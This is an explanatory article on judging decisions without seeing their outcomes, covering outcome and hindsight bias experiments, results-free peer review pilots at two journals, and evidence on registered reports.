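# Judging decisions without seeing their outcomes: results-blind peer review, blinded case review and AI judges

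## What it means to judge a decision without seeing its outcome

Outcome-blind evaluation means judging a decision, plan or study by what its maker knew at the time, without seeing the result. Some scientific journals have sent reviewers papers without their results. Medical researchers have asked doctors to review cases without telling them what happened to the patients. Developers of AI agents can have a language model grade an agent's run with the ending removed. Similarly, chess engines and some statistical models in sport score a move or a shot by the result it should produce on average, regardless of what happened next.

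A good decision made under uncertainty can turn out badly, just as a good bet can lose. The quality of a decision depends on the options available, the probabilities the person deciding could reasonably assign to what might follow, and how much each possible result mattered. It doesn't depend on the actual result, because nobody knew that when the decision was made.

People who judge decisions usually know the outcome. A court hears a malpractice suit after the injury, and a board reviews an investment after the loss. Knowing the outcome can lead to two errors. Outcome bias is rating the same decision higher or lower because of how it turned out, beyond what the result reveals about the decision. Hindsight bias is seeing a known outcome as more predictable than it was. If a patient dies in an operation with a 2% death rate, a reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the danger must have looked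 much greater than 2%, while a reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 2% but still marks the surgeon down because the patient died.

Research on hindsight bias goes back to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. *Hindsight bias*, a forum essay, recounts one of his early experiments, in which students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four groups each learned a different ending, and a fifth learned none. All five then estimated how likely they would have thought each ending beforehand. People who had been told an ending tended to think it had been more likely all along. Hindsight feels like ordinary memory or reasoning, so *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a failure to realise how much seeing an event has changed one's view of the world.

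That experiment has replicated less consistently than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. The two failures may be one study entered twice, since both added the same measure of depressive symptoms and their summaries nearly match.

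Some writers do not separate the two biases, and Bernstein (2016) lists outcome bias among the "aliases" of hindsight bias. There is some evidence for keeping them apart. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018), in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, asked 121 people about a social worker who did not report a child's broken arm. Learning whether the parents were in fact abusive changed how people rated the decision, but their estimates of how likely abuse had been did not explain the change. The study is a conference poster with a modest sample, so it is weak evidence on its own. An experiment that fixed the probabilities in advance provides better evidence.

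### The heart operation

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a set of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other. The students rated the physician's decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

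The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Both versions stated the same 8% risk, so hindsight bias can explain little of the difference. The design probably understated the effect, because each student rated both versions, with other cases in between, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Readers may suspect that a physician knew more than the vignette mentions, and so take a death as a hint that he missed a warning sign. Baron and Hershey addressed this objection with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was no warning sign to miss. In one, a man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

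*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included the vignette in a survey of 2,058 people in the United States, each of whom saw only one ending. The mean rating was 1.66 for the success ending and 0.88 for the death ending. When the same people answered the same version again about four weeks later, the means were 1.64 and 1.04.

This was not quite the same experiment, though, because 8% of patients die from the operation in the success version and 2% do in the failure version. Respondents therefore gave the lower mark to the decision with a quarter of the risk. Toubia and colleagues point out this difference, which makes the result more striking in one way, since the risks can't explain why the failed operation scored worse. But the gap of 0.78 does not measure the effect of the outcome alone, and probably understates it. A smaller discrepancy is that the paper's appendix gives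 a life expectancy of 70 after surgery in both versions, whereas the dataset's online questionnaire gives 70 in *Block: Outcome bias - success* and 75 in *Block: Outcome bias - failure*. If respondents saw the online wording, the operation they marked down also offered twice the gain in life expectancy.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 participants. Each participant saw only one ending, and the risk of death was 8% in every version. Participants had to state that risk correctly before rating the decision. They rated it 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when it ended in success, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

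Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer the survey as each participant, based on that person's other answers. These simulated respondents all rated the operation favourably, with no significant difference between the endings. This is not enough to show that they were immune to outcome bias, because they favoured medical interventions in general. Only 4% of them refused a risky vaccine that about 45% of the humans refused.

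### How much one outcome should count

Outcomes are still evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably learn something from the result. Given the necessary probabilities, the judge can work out how much with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of a new fact.

Say a good choice succeeds 70% of the time and a poor one 60%, and that before seeing the result a judge thinks the choice equally likely to have been good or poor. Then it fails. Good choices fail 30% of the time and poor ones 40%, so:

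P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

P(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54

One failure should lower the judge's probability that the choice was good from 0.50 to 0.43, and one success should raise it from 0.50 to 0.54. A judge who goes from "could be either" to "clearly a bad call" after a single failure has greatly overreacted. A short track record doesn't help much either. Seven successes and three failures, the average result for ten good choices, raise the probability only to about 0.55. A judge would need about 140 independent results to become 95% sure that a run of similar choices was good.

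These numbers depend on the gap between the two success rates, 70% and 60%. If good choices succeeded 95% of the time and poor ones 20%, a single failure would lower the probability that the choice was good from 0.50 to 0.06. Hiding the result would then discard most of the available evidence, whereas with rates of 70% and 60% it discards only a little. A formal model of when blinding helps has to start by weighing this lost evidence against what blinding gains.

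In the heart vignette, learning the outcome should not change the reader's judgment of the decision. The reader already has the odds, and one death in an operation with an 8% death rate adds nothing about whether the physician weighed those odds well. Baron and Hershey could therefore call the whole gap in ratings a bias. Bias is harder to show outside the laboratory. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) replied to a later paper in which Hershey and Baron criticised other research for failing to show that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz thought their logic faulty and argued that one can study the habit without first settling whether it is an error. Anyone designing a review does need to settle that question, though, because if the habit were mostly sound inference, there would be little reason to hide outcomes.

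### The parts of a blinding procedure

A hospital that wants to review bypass decisions like the one in the vignette has to decide what to hide and from whom, who will hide it, when to reveal the result, and what to ask the reviewers.

The hospital has to hide more than the death itself. A letter of condolence in the file reveals it, and the date of the last entry may too. The hospital could also replace the outcome instead of removing it, as Caplan and colleagues did in a medical experiment that paired cases that were identical except for their outcomes.

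The outcome needs to be hidden from whoever selects the cases, as well as from the reviewer. If a hospital reviews only operations after which the patient died, every reviewer knows the outcome before opening the file. This is a realistic worry because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

Whoever hides the outcome has to see the whole case, so that person shouldn't also rate it. The outcome could still influence the raters through the editing, since an editor who knows that the patient died may be more inclined to keep the warning signs in. Baron and Hershey found a hint of this mechanism in their second experiment, where people gave more weight to the reasons in favour of a physician's decision after a good outcome. They found no such shift for patients' decisions and could not explain the difference.

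The hospital may withhold the result permanently, or it may reveal it after the reviewer has recorded a rating, then log any change of mind. The second arrangement is called staged unblinding.

The wording of the question also matters. "Was it right to operate, given what the physician knew?" is about the decision, while an honest answer to "How responsible is the physician for what happened?" may depend on the harm. People often call a decision bad just because it ended badly, so a vague question can introduce the same bias that blinding is meant to prevent.

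Baron and Hershey divide information into what only the decision-maker had, what only the judge has, and what both share. Hiding the outcome removes information that only the judge has, but no version of this procedure can recover what the decision-maker knew and left out of the file. If the physician noticed that the patient looked frail and never wrote it down, the blinded reviewer doesn't know it, and also doesn't see the death that might have hinted at it.

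Outcome-blind evaluation hides the result from the person judging the decision, but many clinical trials do the reverse. An assessor might score a patient's chest pain without knowing whether that patient had surgery or tablets. This is meant to prevent observer bias, which is systematic error in recording an outcome caused by knowing which treatment the patient received. The assessor may still learn the treatment from a surgical scar, just as a reviewer judging the decision may learn from the case file that the patient died.

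A single study may need both. The hospital might want to know whether well-judged operations lead to less pain. If one person scored both the judgment and the pain, that person's expectations could create a link even if none existed. Having two people score them separately, each blind to what the other sees, avoids this.

### Hiding a result and asking people to ignore it

Most people agree that outcomes should not count when judging a decision, but knowing the outcome can still bias their ratings. Asking a judge who has seen the outcome to be fair may therefore not be enough, though it would be much easier than hiding the outcome. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of their 20 students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had rated the successes higher. Aiyer and colleagues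 found a gap of 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Nobody in either study told those people to disregard the outcome before they gave their ratings, so the results show only that holding the principle is not enough. A direct instruction is a stronger remedy, but the evidence on it is divided. Baron and Hershey recount that Fischhoff told people how an event had ended and asked what probability they would have given that ending if they had not known it. Their estimates were still higher than those of people who did not know. But Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue on the blog Data Colada that people generally can ignore information and don't want to. About 70% of the participants in their first studies thought that the information they "should" ignore was helpful. And in the experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory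 influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged with hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85%. When they were then asked to judge in foresight, their average fell to 49.22%, about the same as for the foresight answers overall.

So instructions can work, at least for estimates of probability. It is less clear that they work as well for ratings of a decision's quality, since a person can get the probability right and still rate the physician's decision lower because the patient died. Choosing more intelligent judges may not solve the problem either. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that outcome bias is largely independent of intelligence in university samples when each person sees only one version of a case.

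It hardly matters to whoever runs the review whether judges can't set the outcome aside or won't. Nobody can check afterwards whether a judge followed an instruction to ignore it. When the outcome is hidden instead, someone can at least check the file to see what information the judge had.

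## Journals that reviewed finished papers with the results removed

Scientists who review a paper for a journal normally see the study's results as well as its methods. If reviewers are more lenient towards studies that found an effect, the published literature will make treatments look more effective, and theories better supported, than they are. Researchers call this publication bias, and it mainly works against null results, where a study finds no statistically significant effect.

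Published papers mostly report positive results. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1959 analysis of four journals, which found that 97% of the articles that used significance tests supported the researchers' hypothesis. A similar 2010 analysis of psychology and psychiatry found that the figure was still above 92%. These percentages don't show that reviewers are the cause, because authors may never submit their null results or may mostly test ideas that are likely to be right.

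### How results affect reviewers

Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues isolated the effect of a study's result on its reviewers in a randomised trial published in 2010. They wrote two versions of a fabricated report of a well-designed clinical trial, one with a positive main result and one in which the treatments did not differ. The versions were otherwise identical and followed CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials, according to BioMed Central's *Publication bias* (2009). The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals to one version or the other, and 210 returned a review.

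Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version. Reviewers gave the methods section an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, although the two sections were identical. Emerson and colleagues had also planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version.

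The error counts suggest that the result affected how hard reviewers looked for errors, as well as how they rated what they saw. An editor would have trouble noticing this, because the errors in the null paper were real and the reviews wouldn't show that a positive result would have produced a shorter list. Still, four in five reviewers recommended the null paper, so a null result reduced the chance of publication without ruling it out.

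A study can miss a real effect because it is too small or its measurements are too noisy, so reviewers might defend themselves by saying that a null result can be a sign of weak methods. But weak methods make positive results less trustworthy too. Button and colleagues note that reviewers tend to treat a small sample as a serious flaw when the result is null, but give the researchers credit for finding the effect despite the small sample when the result is positive.

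Suppose researchers run 100 studies, and the effect they are looking for is real in 20 of them. At the usual significance threshold, 5% of the other 80 studies, or four, will find an effect that isn't there. If each study has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, the researchers will find four of the 20 real ones, so half of their eight positive results will be false. If each study has an 80% chance, they will find 16, and only a fifth of their 20 positive results will be false. A reviewer should therefore care about the strength of the design whatever the result. The reviewers in Emerson's trial could read the methods, so they had little need to infer the quality of the methods from the result.

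An older experiment found a bigger gap. In 1977 Michael Mahoney randomly assigned reviewers to one of five versions of a manuscript with the same introduction and methods. According to Button and colleagues, reviewers rated the positive version's methods, scientific contribution and publication merit nearly twice as high as the negative version's. But de Oliveira, in *An interview with Irismar Reis de Oliveira*, says the reviewers were biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views, which is not quite the same as a bias against null results. He puts the number of reviewers at 75, or about 15 for each version.

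Evidence from real submissions is less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found that submitted manuscripts with positive results had 1.30 times the odds of being published, after adjusting for study quality and other features. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with either no bias or a large one. A later experiment with reviewers for a 2015 conference found a smaller effect than most earlier experiments had. According to Discover, these reviewers may have been unusually aware of publication bias because the leaders of the group behind the conference favoured open-science reforms.

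Some null results also never reach reviewers because authors don't write them up. Button and colleagues cite a study of survey experiments in which researchers asked authors why they had not written up their null findings. Of the 26 who replied, 15 thought null results had little chance of publication. Hiding results from reviewers can't get these findings published unless authors hear about the new policy and decide to submit them.

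### The Comparative Political Studies pilot

In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested that journals evaluate research by its procedures alone. Walster and Cleary proposed a similar editorial policy for the social sciences in 1970. *Research on Scientific Journals*, a review of editorial policies, presented the proposal as a "Note to Referees" in which authors would describe their hypotheses and design but not their results. Joseph and Baldwin (2000) wanted editors to decide on a version of the paper without its results and conclusions.

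The political science journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried results-free review in a special issue, which its guest editors, Findley, Jensen and colleagues, describe in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (2016). Their open call, with a deadline in October 2014, invited plans for studies not yet carried out and finished studies with the results and discussion removed. Anyone submitting a finished study also had to document that they had not posted or circulated the results anywhere a reviewer might find them. Neither the reviewers nor the editors saw any results before deciding what to accept. After that, the guest editors checked only that authors had followed the accepted design and explained any departures from it.

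The call drew 19 submissions, nine of them plans for research that had not begun. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight papers without review, some because they were too vague about data and analysis. The other ten went to reviewers, and three were published. Two of these were plans, and for the third the authors had collected their data but not analysed them. Because none was a finished study with its results removed, the pilot is weaker evidence about results-free review of finished papers than its name suggests. Its published papers are closer to registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist.

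One of the three papers had a null result as its main finding. Sarah Bush and colleagues found no evidence that images of authoritarian leaders increase support for the regime in the United Arab Emirates. Findley told Retraction Watch, in *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?*, that a second study had partly null results, and he took this as a sign that wider use of the format would lead to more published null results. He may be right, but three papers are weak evidence. Even if only one paper in ten had a null result, a random set of three would include at least one such paper 27% of the time.

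### Reviewers still imagined the results

Findley and colleagues report that reviewers who could not see the results still repeatedly asked whether the study would advance the debate if its hypotheses turned out to be unsupported. For many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones, they thought it would not. Sometimes the theory seemed so implausible that nobody would learn much from its failure. In other cases a simpler explanation already existed, and a null result would only confirm it. Reviewers also complained that some experiments were so far removed from the theory they were meant to test that a null result would cast doubt on the experiment but not on the theory.

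These are sensible questions, but a reviewer who doesn't know the result should weigh all the results a study might produce by how likely they are, and the pilot's reviewers often seem to have concentrated on the least exciting one. A study with a 10% chance of overturning an accepted theory may well be worth publishing even if it otherwise finds nothing of interest. Such a study gets published under ordinary review when it succeeds, but under results-free review it may never be published.

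The guest editors expected authors to adapt to results-blind review by choosing between two established theories, testing a familiar theory more rigorously, or taking the next small step in a well-developed line of research. Some welcomed a slower accumulation of knowledge that would include a record of failed theories. Others feared that the format would discourage ambitious work on large questions such as inequality and migration.

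Work without a strong theory fared badly for a related reason. Findley and colleagues observe that when authors and reviewers have the results, they tend to discuss which theory the results fit. Without results, reviewers had to judge whether the theory made sense and whether the design could test it, which they couldn't do if the theory was vague. Reviewers rejected papers that listed so many hypotheses that some were sure to succeed, which the editors call "hypothesis trolling". They also asked for much more knowledge of the countries involved. For every submission with fieldwork, they doubted whether its authors knew the place well enough to interpret what they found.

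Both the guest editors and the journal's permanent editors thought the pilot's reviews were better than usual, but they all knew which reviews came from the pilot, and nobody compared them blind with ordinary reviews. Reviewers turned down 16 of 43 requests (37%), compared with 47% at the journal generally, but with so few requests the difference could easily be chance.

One of the reviewers, Matt Winters, told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that reading a paper with no results made him notice how much persuasive writing about results could sway him. He also pointed out that academics already review a lot of work without results when they assess grant proposals and students' research plans.

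### Why the journal stopped

Ben Ansell and David Samuels, the permanent editors of *Comparative Political Studies*, allowed the pilot but told The Monkey Cage that they were unlikely to repeat it. They also wrote a cautionary note, *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research* (2016), for the special issue.

Ansell and Samuels's most damaging objection to the format is that when a study is already finished, its authors know the result even if the reviewers don't. They can run many analyses, write a theory around the one that worked, and then delete the results before submitting. The reviewers will see a clear hypothesis and a suitable test, with no sign that the authors chose both afterwards. Some reviewers in the pilot refused to believe that the submissions were results-free. Ansell and Samuels add that registering a plan in advance would not solve this, because authors could register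 several and submit only the one that succeeded. Registering several plans takes more work, however, and the tactic fails if the journal accepts the plan before the authors have any data.

Another objection was that reviewers who never see the analyses can't ask authors to explain or extend them, as reviewers normally do. The editors would have to do this checking after acceptance. A journal can reduce this problem by sending the complete paper back to the same reviewers, as *BMC Psychology* later did.

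Ansell and Samuels also argued that much important research is valuable for what it finds, and that null results might not be a good use of a journal's limited space. This is harder to answer because a journal has to choose what its readers should spend time on, as well as judge whether a study was soundly designed, and a surprising result may be a good reason to choose a paper. A hospital reviewing a surgeon, by contrast, can ask whether the operation was a sound choice and ignore whether the patient survived. Results-free review therefore makes more sense for a journal that wants to publish every sound study than for one that selects a few dozen important papers a year.

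The format suited some kinds of research better than others. Nearly all the submissions were experiments or similar to experiments, and none was qualitative, although the guest editors had tried to reach qualitative researchers. Findley and colleagues thought the journal's reputation for quantitative work might partly explain this. They also thought that a historian or ethnographer who develops a theory while working through the evidence may be unable to describe the study without its findings. Jacobs (2019) is more optimistic. He reviewed published observational studies and concluded that much observational research, especially qualitative research, has features that would make results-blind review credible.

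The guest editors still wanted a leading journal to offer results-free review as one option among several, but not to make it compulsory, which they expected would make research more uniform. They also acknowledged a drawback for finished papers. Authors usually present their work at conferences and revise it before submission, but those who must keep their results secret lose that feedback, and some of the pilot's submissions were less polished as a result.

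### The BMC Psychology pilot

*BMC Psychology* tested the procedure more directly, since it used only finished studies. Its publisher, BioMed Central, announced the project as the first randomised controlled trial of whether results-free review could reduce publication bias. The first ten authors to opt in would all receive results-free review, to check that the process worked. After that, the journal would randomly assign volunteers to results-free or ordinary review.

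Authors submitted a complete manuscript, but reviewers at first saw only the rationale and methods. The journal could accept the paper in principle based on those sections. The same reviewers then read the full manuscript, and the journal could reverse its decision only if the results and discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without good reason.

Recruitment began in December 2016. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, by Button, Clark and colleagues, gives interim figures for the opening phase, which had no comparison group and by then aimed to recruit 20 papers. Of the first 50 research articles submitted, 14 (28%) had joined. Six had received a first decision: two were accepted in principle, three were sent back for revision, and one was rejected with an invitation to resubmit. Two had reached a final decision, and one of those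 was accepted.

First decisions on those six papers took an average of 46 days, against 82 days for ordinary submissions to the journal. The comparison unfairly favours the new process, because eight of the 14 papers had no decision yet and the average left out whichever were taking longest. Button and colleagues thought the early figures suggested the process was feasible, since its editorial decisions, review times and acceptance rates were no worse than the journal's averages and perhaps slightly better.

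Zorana Zupan and colleagues, whose article was the first to come through the pilot, told BioMed Central that they had opted in because their study did not support its hypotheses and they knew about the bias against null results. That was a reasonable choice, but if many authors reason the same way, the label "results-free" becomes evidence of a null result. Suppose half of all finished studies have null results, and 40% of authors with null results opt in, compared with 10% of those with positive results. Then four out of five papers in the scheme will have null results, and a reviewer who realises this can guess the outcome. Findley and colleagues worried about the same inference.

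Koula Asimakopoulou, who handled the paper as associate editor, found that the format helped her concentrate on the methods. She also felt she was reviewing half a paper, and worried that a study with excellent methods might have an incomprehensible or badly executed analysis. Reviewers knew who the authors were, and a reader commenting on BioMed Central's article suggested that they might rely more on the authors' reputations when the results were hidden.

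The planned randomised trial appears never to have been completed and may never have started. No results from it seem to have been published. BioMed Central still described it as a future step when Zupan's article came out. BMC Psychology now calls the whole period from 2016 to 2020 a pilot that authors could opt into. It has closed the scheme and returned to using only its standard open review, in which reviewers see the results from the start.

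### What the pilots leave unknown

The two pilots show that results-free review can work on a small scale. Editors found willing reviewers, some authors volunteered, and at least one null result from each pilot was published. The pilots can't show that ordinary review would have rejected those papers, because no similar papers went through it for comparison. *BMC Psychology* might well have accepted its null results anyway, since its policy was already to publish all sound research regardless of how interesting it was.

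Randomly assigning papers after their authors had opted in would have solved much of this. Both groups would have contained the same kind of volunteer, so the large number of null results among them would not have distorted the comparison. But a trial would have needed far more papers than *BMC Psychology* had recruited, which was 14 of all kinds from its first 50 submissions. Suppose results-free review raised the acceptance rate for null papers from 80% to 97%, closing the whole gap that Emerson and colleagues found in reviewers' recommendations. A trial would need roughly 100 null papers, split between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. A smaller effect, which seems more likely, would require a much larger trial, probably across many journals.

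*Results-blind review* surveyed 203 members of editorial boards and found them open to reviewing papers without results, but somewhat hesitant to adopt a new process. The *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends a pilot for research on search engines and recommender systems, in which authors would submit one version with results and one without. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of results-free and ordinary review for real submissions.

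Researchers could answer part of the question without waiting for authors to volunteer. They could repeat Emerson's trial and add a third version of the fabricated manuscript that contained no results. Mahoney included such a version in 1977, but had only about 15 reviewers for each version. A larger trial could show whether reviewers who see no results find as many planted errors as those who see a null result, or as few as those who see a positive one.

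## Registered reports, which accept a study before its results exist

A registered report is a research article that a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows what the study will find. The authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan. If these pass review, the journal commits to publishing the finished paper whatever the results are.

Under results-free review, authors can still fit their hypothesis to results that only they have seen. Reviewing the plan first makes this much harder, because authors who haven't collected their data have no results to fit.

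### How the format works

Suppose some psychologists want to test whether losing a night's sleep makes people take bigger risks with money. In Stage 1, they send a journal their introduction, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. As *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* explains, reviewers assess how important the question is and how well the methods could answer it. The editor then accepts the plan, rejects it or asks for revisions. If the reviewers think 40 participants are too few, the psychologists can still recruit more, whereas reviewers of a finished paper can only criticize the sample size.

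A plan that passes Stage 1 receives in-principle acceptance, the journal's commitment to publish the paper if the authors follow the plan. They then run the experiment. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval.

In Stage 2, the psychologists add their results and discussion, and the paper goes back to reviewers, who check that the psychologists did what they had promised, that the data are good enough to test the hypothesis, and that the conclusions follow from the results. For example, the reviewers might check whether the sleep-deprived participants really stayed awake, because the experiment didn't test its hypothesis if half of them dozed off. If they all stayed awake and took no more risks than anyone else, the psychologists have a null result, and the journal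 has to publish it. *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a template that any journal can adapt, bars editors from basing their decisions on how important, novel or clear the results seem.

Authors can also report analyses they hadn't planned, as long as they label them exploratory. If the psychologists notice that sleep loss affected only the younger participants, they can say so, but readers will know that nobody predicted it.

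Authors normally have to find a journal before they begin. Peer Community In Registered Reports, a non-profit platform launched in 2021, instead organises both stages of review itself and recommends the papers that pass (O'Mahony, 2023, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*). Authors can then choose among its partner journals, which don't need to review the paper again. For example, *Royal Society Open Science* accepted *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* without further outside review after the platform had recommended the finished paper.

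### A forerunner in parapsychology

Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at the University of Utrecht, proposed a similar procedure in 1974. He wanted researchers to write everything in their papers except the data and their interpretation, and to run their experiments only after an editor had promised to publish the study. He hoped this would stop them from reporting only their successes or changing their hypotheses to fit the results.

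Johnson and his colleague Sybo Schouten then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published registered reports alongside ordinary papers from 1976 to 1993. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, point out that its procedure was looser than today's. The journal reviewed each plan but did not review the study again after the data came in. It also seems not to have kept the plans, so nobody can check whether researchers followed them.

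*The Lancet*, a medical journal, reviewed study plans until 2015, but O'Mahony notes that it didn't promise to publish the results regardless of what they showed. The modern format began in 2013 at *Cortex*, after the psychologist Chris Chambers suggested it to the journal.

### How often registered reports support their hypotheses

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

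The 96% is much harder to explain than the 44%. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, and each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of the papers would have positive results. To reach 96%, researchers would have to be right nearly every time and also run studies that hardly ever missed a real effect. The 44% is what one would expect if about half of the hypotheses were true, given the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none.

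Reviewer bias can explain only a little of the gap. If 44% of all studies had positive results, and journals published 97.3% of the positive papers and 80% of the null ones (the rates at which Emerson's reviewers recommended publication), then 49% of published papers would be positive. To reach 96%, journals would have to publish only about one null result in 30.

So unless the two groups of papers tested very different hypotheses, most of the missing null results must disappear before any reviewer sees them. Authors may never write them up, may try other analyses until one gives a positive result, or may rewrite the hypothesis to match what they found. The main advantage of registered reports over results-free review is that accepting the plan first makes such reworking much harder.

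Registered reports and ordinary papers may have tested different hypotheses. O'Mahony notes that researchers may use registered reports for ideas they doubt, since in-principle acceptance protects them if the idea fails. That could explain why registered reports have a positive result rate of 44% when it might otherwise have been 60%, but not why the rate for ordinary papers is so high that it would be barely possible even if all their hypotheses were true.

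The parapsychology journal provides a check on this explanation. Wiseman and colleagues found that 8.4% of 131 tests in its registered reports were statistically significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in its other papers. If psychic powers don't exist, all these hypotheses are false, so the difference can't be due to some authors choosing riskier ones. About 5% of the tests in each group should then have been significant by chance. The registered reports came fairly close to that rate, while the other papers had more than five times as many significant results as expected.

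Wiseman and Watt classified the experiments without knowing which were registered, because an assistant had removed the page that identified them. The kind of psychic ability under study and the year of publication didn't explain the difference either. But more careful researchers may have been more likely to register their plans, and a badly run experiment can produce positive results even if its author reports everything honestly, for example when a participant in a telepathy experiment overhears the answer.

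Replications may also contribute to the gap, but removing them closes only a small part of it. Journals have used registered reports to repeat well-known experiments, many of which fail when repeated. According to O'Mahony, the rate of positive results in Scheel's registered reports was between 43% and 50%, depending on whether replications were included.

Scheel's comparison had two other weaknesses. Only three of the journals in the sample had published both kinds of paper, so the journals that offer registered reports may have had higher standards than the others. Researchers may also put their successful hypothesis first in an ordinary paper, while in a registered report they keep the order in their plan.

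O'Mahony's own comparison deals with both problems. She matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period that were as similar in topic, design and population as she could find. Of these, 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary papers had hypotheses, and she examined every one. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. The figures for full support alone were 35% and 62%.

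The gap is 32 percentage points in O'Mahony's data, compared with 52 in Scheel's. This suggests that Scheel's design exaggerated the difference, although the two measures aren't quite the same. Scheel and colleagues counted papers, while O'Mahony averaged the share of hypotheses that succeeded within each paper. O'Mahony didn't match the papers by author, so her comparison can't rule out that more careful researchers choose the format. She and her fellow coders also knew which papers were registered reports when they decided whether a hypothesis had succeeded.

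### Whether the studies are better

A larger share of null results would not be an improvement if the studies were weak. In 2021, Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues published a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers from psychology and neuroscience. Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics and came from the same journals at around the same time.

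According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), each reviewer assessed one registered report and one matching paper, in random order. They first read the introduction and methods and rated the paper on eight criteria, such as the rigour of the methods and the novelty of the question. After reading the results and discussion, they rated it on seven more. Finally they read the title and abstract and gave four overall ratings.

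On average, the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The differences were large for rigour of methods, rigour of analysis and overall quality. They were close to zero for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research, and on these two criteria the data are also consistent with a slight advantage for ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* similarly describes the two groups as no different in novelty and creativity.

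Soderberg's reviewers rated the methods before they saw the results, so a null result could not have lowered that rating as it did in Emerson's trial. If they had seen the results first, the registered reports might have lost some of their advantage, because null results are more common among them.

The reviewers weren't supposed to know which paper was the registered report, but O'Mahony says most of them identified it correctly. Reviewers who approved of the format may then have given it higher marks. The Publication Plan's *Are Registered Reports living up to expectations?* reports that even reviewers who were neutral or sceptical about the format rated the two kinds of paper about equally for novelty, importance and creativity. That counts against the complaint that registered reports are dull, but it doesn't show that the large differences in rigour would have remained with better blinding.

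Including papers by the same lead authors helped reduce self-selection, but a researcher may still save their most careful project for a registered report. The Center for Open Science, which promotes the format and has employed the study's two lead authors, calls the evidence preliminary and wants a randomised trial. Nosek et al. (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, set out a plan for one, which would be more informative than another matched comparison.

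### What the economics and accounting journals learned

The *Journal of Development Economics* began offering registered reports in March 2018, under the name "pre-results review". *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*, by Foster, Karlan and colleagues, describes the first year or so. By July 2019 the journal had received 46 plans and decided on 30, of which it accepted five, or about 17%, compared with 6 to 8% of ordinary submissions. Even if it rejected all 16 plans still under review, the rate would be 11%. Authors who write a detailed plan may have better projects, so the higher rate doesn't show that the journal's standards were lower.

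Reviewers often found plans hard to judge. Foster and colleagues call a full set of results tables a "crutch" because it makes a decision easier without necessarily making it better. One author, David McKenzie of the World Bank, found the reviews shorter and more constructive than usual. Staff from a Berkeley transparency initiative that helped run the pilot interviewed 12 authors, and almost all thought the process had improved their research. They may have been polite because their interviewers had helped run the pilot, but some described specific benefits. One said that preparing the submission had made her and her co-author work out their analysis in much more detail.

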